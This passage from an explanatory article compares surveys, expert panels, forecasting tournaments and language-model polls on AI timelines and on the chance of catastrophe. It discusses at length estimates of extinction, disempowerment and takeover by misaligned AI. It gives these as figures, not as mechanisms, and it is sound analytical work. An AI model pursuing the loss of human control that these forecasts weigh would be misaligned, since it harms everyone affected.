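Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate their own contribution.

If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only

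$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger. Behind METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is a measured speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Acceleration can have causes other than automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, when AI was contributing very little to research. Around that time, companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic's scores might have jumped in spring 2026 because the company was catching up with its rivals or had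 increased its training compute by an unusual amount. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Even if AI caused most of the current acceleration, as METR thinks, a doubling doesn't show that $r$ is above 1. If AI suddenly doubles the amount of research a company does each month, progress at first goes twice as fast whatever $r$ is. If the hardware stays the same, progress then keeps speeding up if $r$ is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below. Anthropic's hardware has been growing, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far. That is only mild evidence for a high $r$, because a bottleneck might not appear until AI does much more of the work.

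Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, though METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra calculates, by naive extrapolation, that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. If $r$ is below 1, the acceleration would not compound for long without more chips.

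## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

The timeline and takeoff models come from a small group of people who read and criticise each other's work. Surveys reach many more researchers, most of whom have never built such a model. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published in at least one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues released the results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which a journal published in October 2025.

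The respondents mostly expected a slow takeoff. AI Impacts asked them to imagine that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. But the median respondent also saw an "even chance" that a popular argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly right, namely that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

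The 2023 answers are now old. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by mid-2026. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and promised the results soon, but researchers were still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

### The 5% figure

The survey's most quoted result is its estimate of the chance that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the general version of this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, a wide disagreement that the median does not show.

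AI Impacts gave other respondents one of two variants at random. The median was again 5% when the question was limited to catastrophes within 100 years, which makes sense if people expect most of the danger in that period. It rose to 10% when the question was limited to catastrophes caused by humans being unable to control AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more likely than one from all causes together. Different people answered each variant, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

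The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, although the respondents' expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If they had thought that shorter timelines left less time to prepare, their risk estimates should have risen. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts seems right to take this as evidence that the result isn't due to worried specialists. The matching medians also suggest that many respondents used 5% to mean "unlikely but possible", without having worked out a probability.

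Asking the question differently can produce a far lower estimate. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* describes a 2023 study in which people asked for a percentage gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the researchers asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

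Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that her respondents meant probabilities as small as one in a million. Someone who believed that but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. These are good reasons not to read 5% as one in a million. But no way of asking is neutral, and a comparison with lightning strikes may lower answers just as a percentage scale raises them.

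#### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

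This objection applies to one of the questions about extinction. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, but some respondents may have given each outcome a share just because it was listed. The three versions of the other extinction question didn't ask respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and their medians were still at least 5%.

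Dietterich also doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complains that the questions included no explanation of how AI would cause extinction. Grace agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable, but she defends the survey because the answers disprove the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. They do disprove it, but they range from 0% to 100%, so they don't establish how large the risk is.

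### Who takes part

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted answered at least one question. Roughly half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, so the survey directly establishes this view for only

$$0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.075$$

or 7.5% of the people contacted. To say anything about AI researchers in general, we have to assume that the other 85% have similar opinions.

AI Impacts tried to make this assumption reasonable. It paid people $50 to take part, and its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been safety researchers.

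AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't answered. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as researchers overall. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she gets too many such emails, and had suspected that junior people would have more time to reply.

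None of these differences looks large enough to change the median much. But AI Impacts could only check traits that appear in public records, which usually don't include a person's opinion of AI risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Some of them may have shared Dietterich's view of the survey, and if so, the published answers are somewhat too pessimistic.

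### Why similar questions give different dates

Grace and colleagues got very different dates from questions that mean nearly the same thing. The table shows when respondents in 2023 expected the chance of full automation to reach 50%.

| What AI Impacts asked about | Years from 2023 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, with respondents choosing the year | 17 | 2040 |
| Every task, with respondents choosing the probability | 34 | 2057 |
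| Every task, both groups combined | 24 | 2047 |
| Progress so far in the respondent's own field, extrapolated | 19 | 2042 |
| Every occupation, both groups combined | 93 | 2116 |

Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were given fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave a probability for each. Estimates of the time to a 50% chance were twice as long in the second format. The reason isn't clear, but people may assume that the dates listed are sensible ones, and so save some of their probability for 50 years away.

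The gap between tasks and occupations is much harder to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks, yet respondents put it 69 years later. This isn't a fluke, since the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably name a later date. The question about tasks, unlike the one about occupations, also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap.

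The date also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date, although two of the three think it more likely to happen later. An analyst who instead took the median of the three people's 50% dates would report a later year. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

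A claim such as "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" could therefore be off by decades because of the wording alone. The forecast is also unstable. It moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. It could easily have moved as far again since. Repeated panels, such as the one behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, are better at tracking such changes.

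### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) groups the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories and reports that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk. The team thought that asking researchers for probabilities was the wrong approach, arguing that surveys like the AI Impacts one treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a question about extinction leaves no room for other concerns.

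The 3% is the share of researchers who worry most about existential risk, while the 5% median is an estimate of the chance of extinction, so the two figures don't conflict. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The answers also varied widely, and only 10.6% of researchers named the most common worry, malicious use. Existential risk was named by 3.4%, alignment and control by 4%, and disempowerment by 1%. Together these come to at most 8.4% of researchers, since the team could put one answer in several categories.

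The two surveys' results are more similar than their headlines suggest. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Researchers' disagreement about danger also stems partly from disagreement about whether AGI will arrive at all. About half the sample thought AGI inevitable. They were more likely than the rest to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

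The London survey also has a non-response problem. Its official response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people in the final results were only 4.3% of those invited. The team offered no payment. An open question is still better for finding out what researchers care about. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers were valuable for what they revealed about current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. For the same reason, the 3% is not evidence that existential risk is low.

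### Safety specialists

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed attendees before the event. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

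The question didn't mention AI, so these figures include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could end human control. One respondent said most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't count the disappearance of humans as we know them as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence.

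The median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of answers ranged from 2031 to 2036. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. This is easier than automating every occupation, and the survey came more than two years after the AI Impacts one, so differences of opinion can explain only part of the gap between 2033 and 2116. Short timelines are also common outside AI safety. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect AGI-like systems within a few years.

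Attendees with shorter timelines tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak ($r = -0.25$). Differences in timelines account for around 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no relationship. But nearly everybody at the summit had fairly short timelines, and the link could be stronger in a group that also included people who expect AGI in 2100.

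#### Selection by belief

Several readers of the results objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them essays promoting those ideas, and then polled them. This critic thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the group was selected but thought the essays had little influence, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another critic would have liked more of the strongest opponents of the consensus, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers.

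Selection could explain the whole gap between the specialists and other researchers. Suppose that a researcher's chance of becoming a safety specialist is proportional to the risk they see, so somebody who says 40% is four times as likely to become one as somebody who says 10%. The 2023 answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The mean among the specialists would then be

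$$\frac{16.2^2 + 23^2}{16.2} \approx 49$$

or 49%, well above the summit's 34%, even if nobody changed their mind after studying the subject. The high figures at the summit are therefore not evidence that people become more worried as they learn more. Specialists may still be right, since a doctor who chose cancer research because cancer seemed dangerous can know a lot about cancer. But readers have to judge their arguments, because the average of their numbers mostly reflects who came.

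The same problem affects estimates of when AGI will arrive. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to work on AI safety, and many who worry about AI's present harms call their field AI ethics and wouldn't attend such a summit.

#### Interviews about automated research

Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but let them give their reasons. In August and September 2025, researchers interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and from universities including Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics and gradually become AI developers themselves, but disagreed about what would happen next.

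Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The company researchers can see unreleased systems that academics can't, but they have also chosen to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress. Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, academics will have less and less evidence for judging whether explosive growth is likely, and surveys of published authors will become less informative about takeoff.

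### Support for slowing down

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). The public seems to feel similarly. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

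Neither result implies a particular probability of catastrophe. A person who puts the risk at 1% might want to slow AI progress because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. Another who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown in one country because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead. People may also want slower progress to protect their jobs. Support for a slowdown is better evidence of whether governments will act than of what will happen if they don't.

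### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 survey, using the same wording. The prompt also asked for a 90% interval, a likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran each model five times at every available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. In 88% of answers at the default settings, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

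This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts would be, because the models learned from much the same text, including the published surveys and public statements by people like Hubinger, and their developers trained them in similar ways to give measured answers. About 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If the models are repeating a rough average of what people have written, counting their answers alongside the surveys would count the same opinions twice.

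A standard formula shows how little a large number of models adds when their errors are related. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ models are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, the 241 models would be worth about two. Even those two would be independent only of each other, and could still share a bias with the human writers they learned from.

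Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple averaging. Models that cost more to use, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. At the maximum reasoning setting, the estimates barely changed, but the upper end of the 90% interval rose by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium reasoning. Better models' estimates might reflect some insight into what AI can do, or they might just reproduce the specialist literature more faithfully, where the estimates are higher. Newer models' estimates agree more closely than older models' but aren't higher, which fits the second explanation slightly better. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and asking them the same question. If their answers still clustered around 10%, copying those numbers could no longer explain the agreement, though the models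 would still have learned from the same human arguments.

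## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Survey respondents usually answer once, alone, and gain nothing by being right. Forecasting tournaments and standing panels use smaller groups. Depending on the project, organizers reward accuracy, have participants explain their estimates and debate one another, repeat questions to see who has changed their mind, and check the answers once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run a well-known example of each.

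### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute had 169 people forecast disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters. The rest were specialists, around 30 of them in AI. Over four stages they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote up their reasoning, with prizes for good explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

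| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the specialists' figures are almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The groups differ less on the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure puts it at about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the specialists, so they mostly disagree about whether AI will kill enough people to count as a catastrophe. Neither question covers a takeover that leaves most people alive, so these figures are lower than estimates of takeover would be.

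The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, although they put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly double their figure for an AI catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Some of the gap came from timelines. In a follow-up survey, participants had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. Assuming AGI and extending the period to 2200 therefore narrowed the gap from about ninefold to just over twofold. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question did not define extinction.

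#### Rewarding a forecast of extinction

Nobody can collect on a correct forecast of extinction, and this breaks the usual way of rewarding accuracy. Under a common rule, the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event probability $p$ pays a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if it happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true chance is $q$ therefore expects to pay

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$ expects a score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. This is smallest when $p = q$, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction if it happened, so the first term drops out. Only $(1-q)p^2$ remains, and it is smallest when $p$ is zero. A forecaster who cared only about the score would answer 0% even if they thought extinction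 almost certain.

The institute got around this by using reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The organisers can calculate these scores straight away, and the method gives participants a reason to listen to the other side. But it rewards accuracy about other forecasters' views, which may all be wrong.

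People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. These would be the figures to trust if people who were good at predicting others' forecasts were also more accurate about the distant future. Hadshar offers a simpler explanation for the superforecasters' high scores, which is that they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists, and the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another.

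#### Why few people changed their minds

Few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The arguments they exchanged help to explain this, because no event between June and October 2022 could have settled them. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to track them down. The more worried participants replied that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable without hunting anyone, for example by cooling it to suit its own purposes. Teams also disagreed about whether people would let AI run critical systems. Some thought this would look too risky, and others thought it would be too efficient to resist.

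Participants who gave a high probability to one risk, including AI, also tended to give high probabilities to the others. Specialists across all fields put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%, according to the tournament's co-author in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A good argument about AI may do little to change a low estimate that comes from a general belief that humanity will manage to survive.

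Each side also had a reason not to defer to the other. The superforecasters had earned their record of accuracy on short-term questions about politics and economics. The specialists knew more about AI, but many had chosen their field because they thought AI was dangerous. One critic later complained that most participants knew little about AI and mistook that year's progress for hype. Participants made their final updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since studied the dispute more closely in a project with 22 participants, described in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

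### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and on all four AI did better than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
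|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists' forecasts were clearly better here, though they too thought the Olympiad result very unlikely. The ratio between the two columns measures how strongly each outcome favours the specialists. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the outcomes are independent, and all of them reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they are treated as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

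The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The specialists also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Specialists in both fields may have been too optimistic about their own technology, and AI may have happened to progress quickly.

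Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. This was partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

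### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project surveys the same people every month. It began in June 2025 with computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the first rounds, reports that the panel had 339 experts and that about half of the spread in their forecasts came from individual uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people.

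#### AGI by 2050, with a condition

The panel's eighth survey, or "wave", ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute uses professionals' 2025 performance as the standard, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better with AI's help.

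The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to read 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is closer to

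$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40%. On the same reasoning the chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in about 2057. This multiplies medians from a group, so it is only approximate.

Even so, the panel's estimate is far lower than that of the AI Futures Project, which in November gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Some of the difference comes from the question, which requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists. That agreement could take years of argument, and a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. The panel also answered six months earlier. But these reasons can hardly explain why the project puts substantial probability on 2027 while the panel gives only a 20% chance by 2039 to a lower level of capability.

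#### What changed after nine months

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents answered on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed.

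The same people answered each time, so a change in who took part can't explain the rise, but the rise is small. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. A higher level doesn't imply an earlier AGI or a worse future. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

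The panel's forecast of AI time horizons started to look out of date before the survey had closed. Panelists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already in the range that panelists had forecast for December.

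Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year takes about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which was METR's old estimate of the trend. At the pace METR was finding by early 2026, a doubling every three and a half months, the horizon would have reached almost eight hours by December. The panelists may not have noticed that the trend had changed, or they may have expected it to slow down again.

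#### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's best-known early result was also wrong. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The question had instead asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for reality.

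An expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", 28% "slow" and 49% "moderate". That expert thinks "rapid" has no chance of being the most popular answer, but under the original wording would have counted as giving it a 23% chance. Panelists would also be choosing the closest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" in 2030 wouldn't necessarily mean that everything in that description had come true.

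Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the mistake within days, and the institute corrected its report and announcement. It now describes the 23% figure as a prediction about what panelists will say. Readers can't work out the experts' probabilities from that figure without further information.

#### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The conditional medians in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

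| Assumed progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert considers a catastrophe this century five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. In their comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of the world's population. An expert who accepts these figures but has since ruled out slow progress should put the probability of a catastrophe this century above 5%.

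The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for nearly the same event. The two projects recruited different people, and the newer panel includes many economists and policy researchers, so the difference between the estimates doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

Both groups gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about serious accidents, as they were about the early steps of Carlsmith's argument, though they gave extinction a far lower probability than the experts did.

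The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Compared with slow progress, the panel therefore associates rapid progress with five times the risk of an AI catastrophe this century and ten more years of life expectancy.

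### Whether a good record carries over to rare and distant events

Superforecasters have earned some trust by beating other people on many questions, and they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists who all know each other. A study of about a million questions on four platforms found that forecasters' collective probabilities generally matched how often events happened in 12 fields, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But the study also found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, and its longest forecasts covered years rather than generations.

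Forecasters have been less accurate about AI itself. Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI seems to have solved one in September, according to Todd, who had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

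Despite these misses, some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

If the superforecasters now accepted that AGI would arrive by 2070, their own answers in the follow-up survey imply that they should raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to about 1%, still well below the 6% that specialists gave on the same assumption. Their poor record on the speed of AI progress is a good reason to distrust their timelines, but a much weaker reason to doubt their belief that humans would survive AGI.

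The most direct evidence comes from the tournament, where the institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Short-run skill may be irrelevant to questions about 2100, or 38 questions, many of them easy or unrelated to AI, may have been too few to detect a link.

Some forecasters with strong records are also very worried. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group known for its results in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. Takeover is a broader event than mass death, which the tournament superforecasters put at 2.13%, but the two estimates are still hard to reconcile.

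Waiting won't help much either. If the century ends without an AI catastrophe, that will favour the superforecasters' 2.13% over the specialists' 12% by a factor of only

$$\frac{1-0.0213}{1-0.12} \approx 1.1$$

A catastrophe would favour the specialists' forecast by almost six to one, but that evidence would come too late to be much use. Testing a 2% forecast properly takes many similar events, which extinction forecasters, unlike election forecasters, can't collect. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, also considers excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

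The tournament's next batch of questions, due in 2030, will at least test forecasts made several years ahead. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists.

#### Metaculus and AI forecasters

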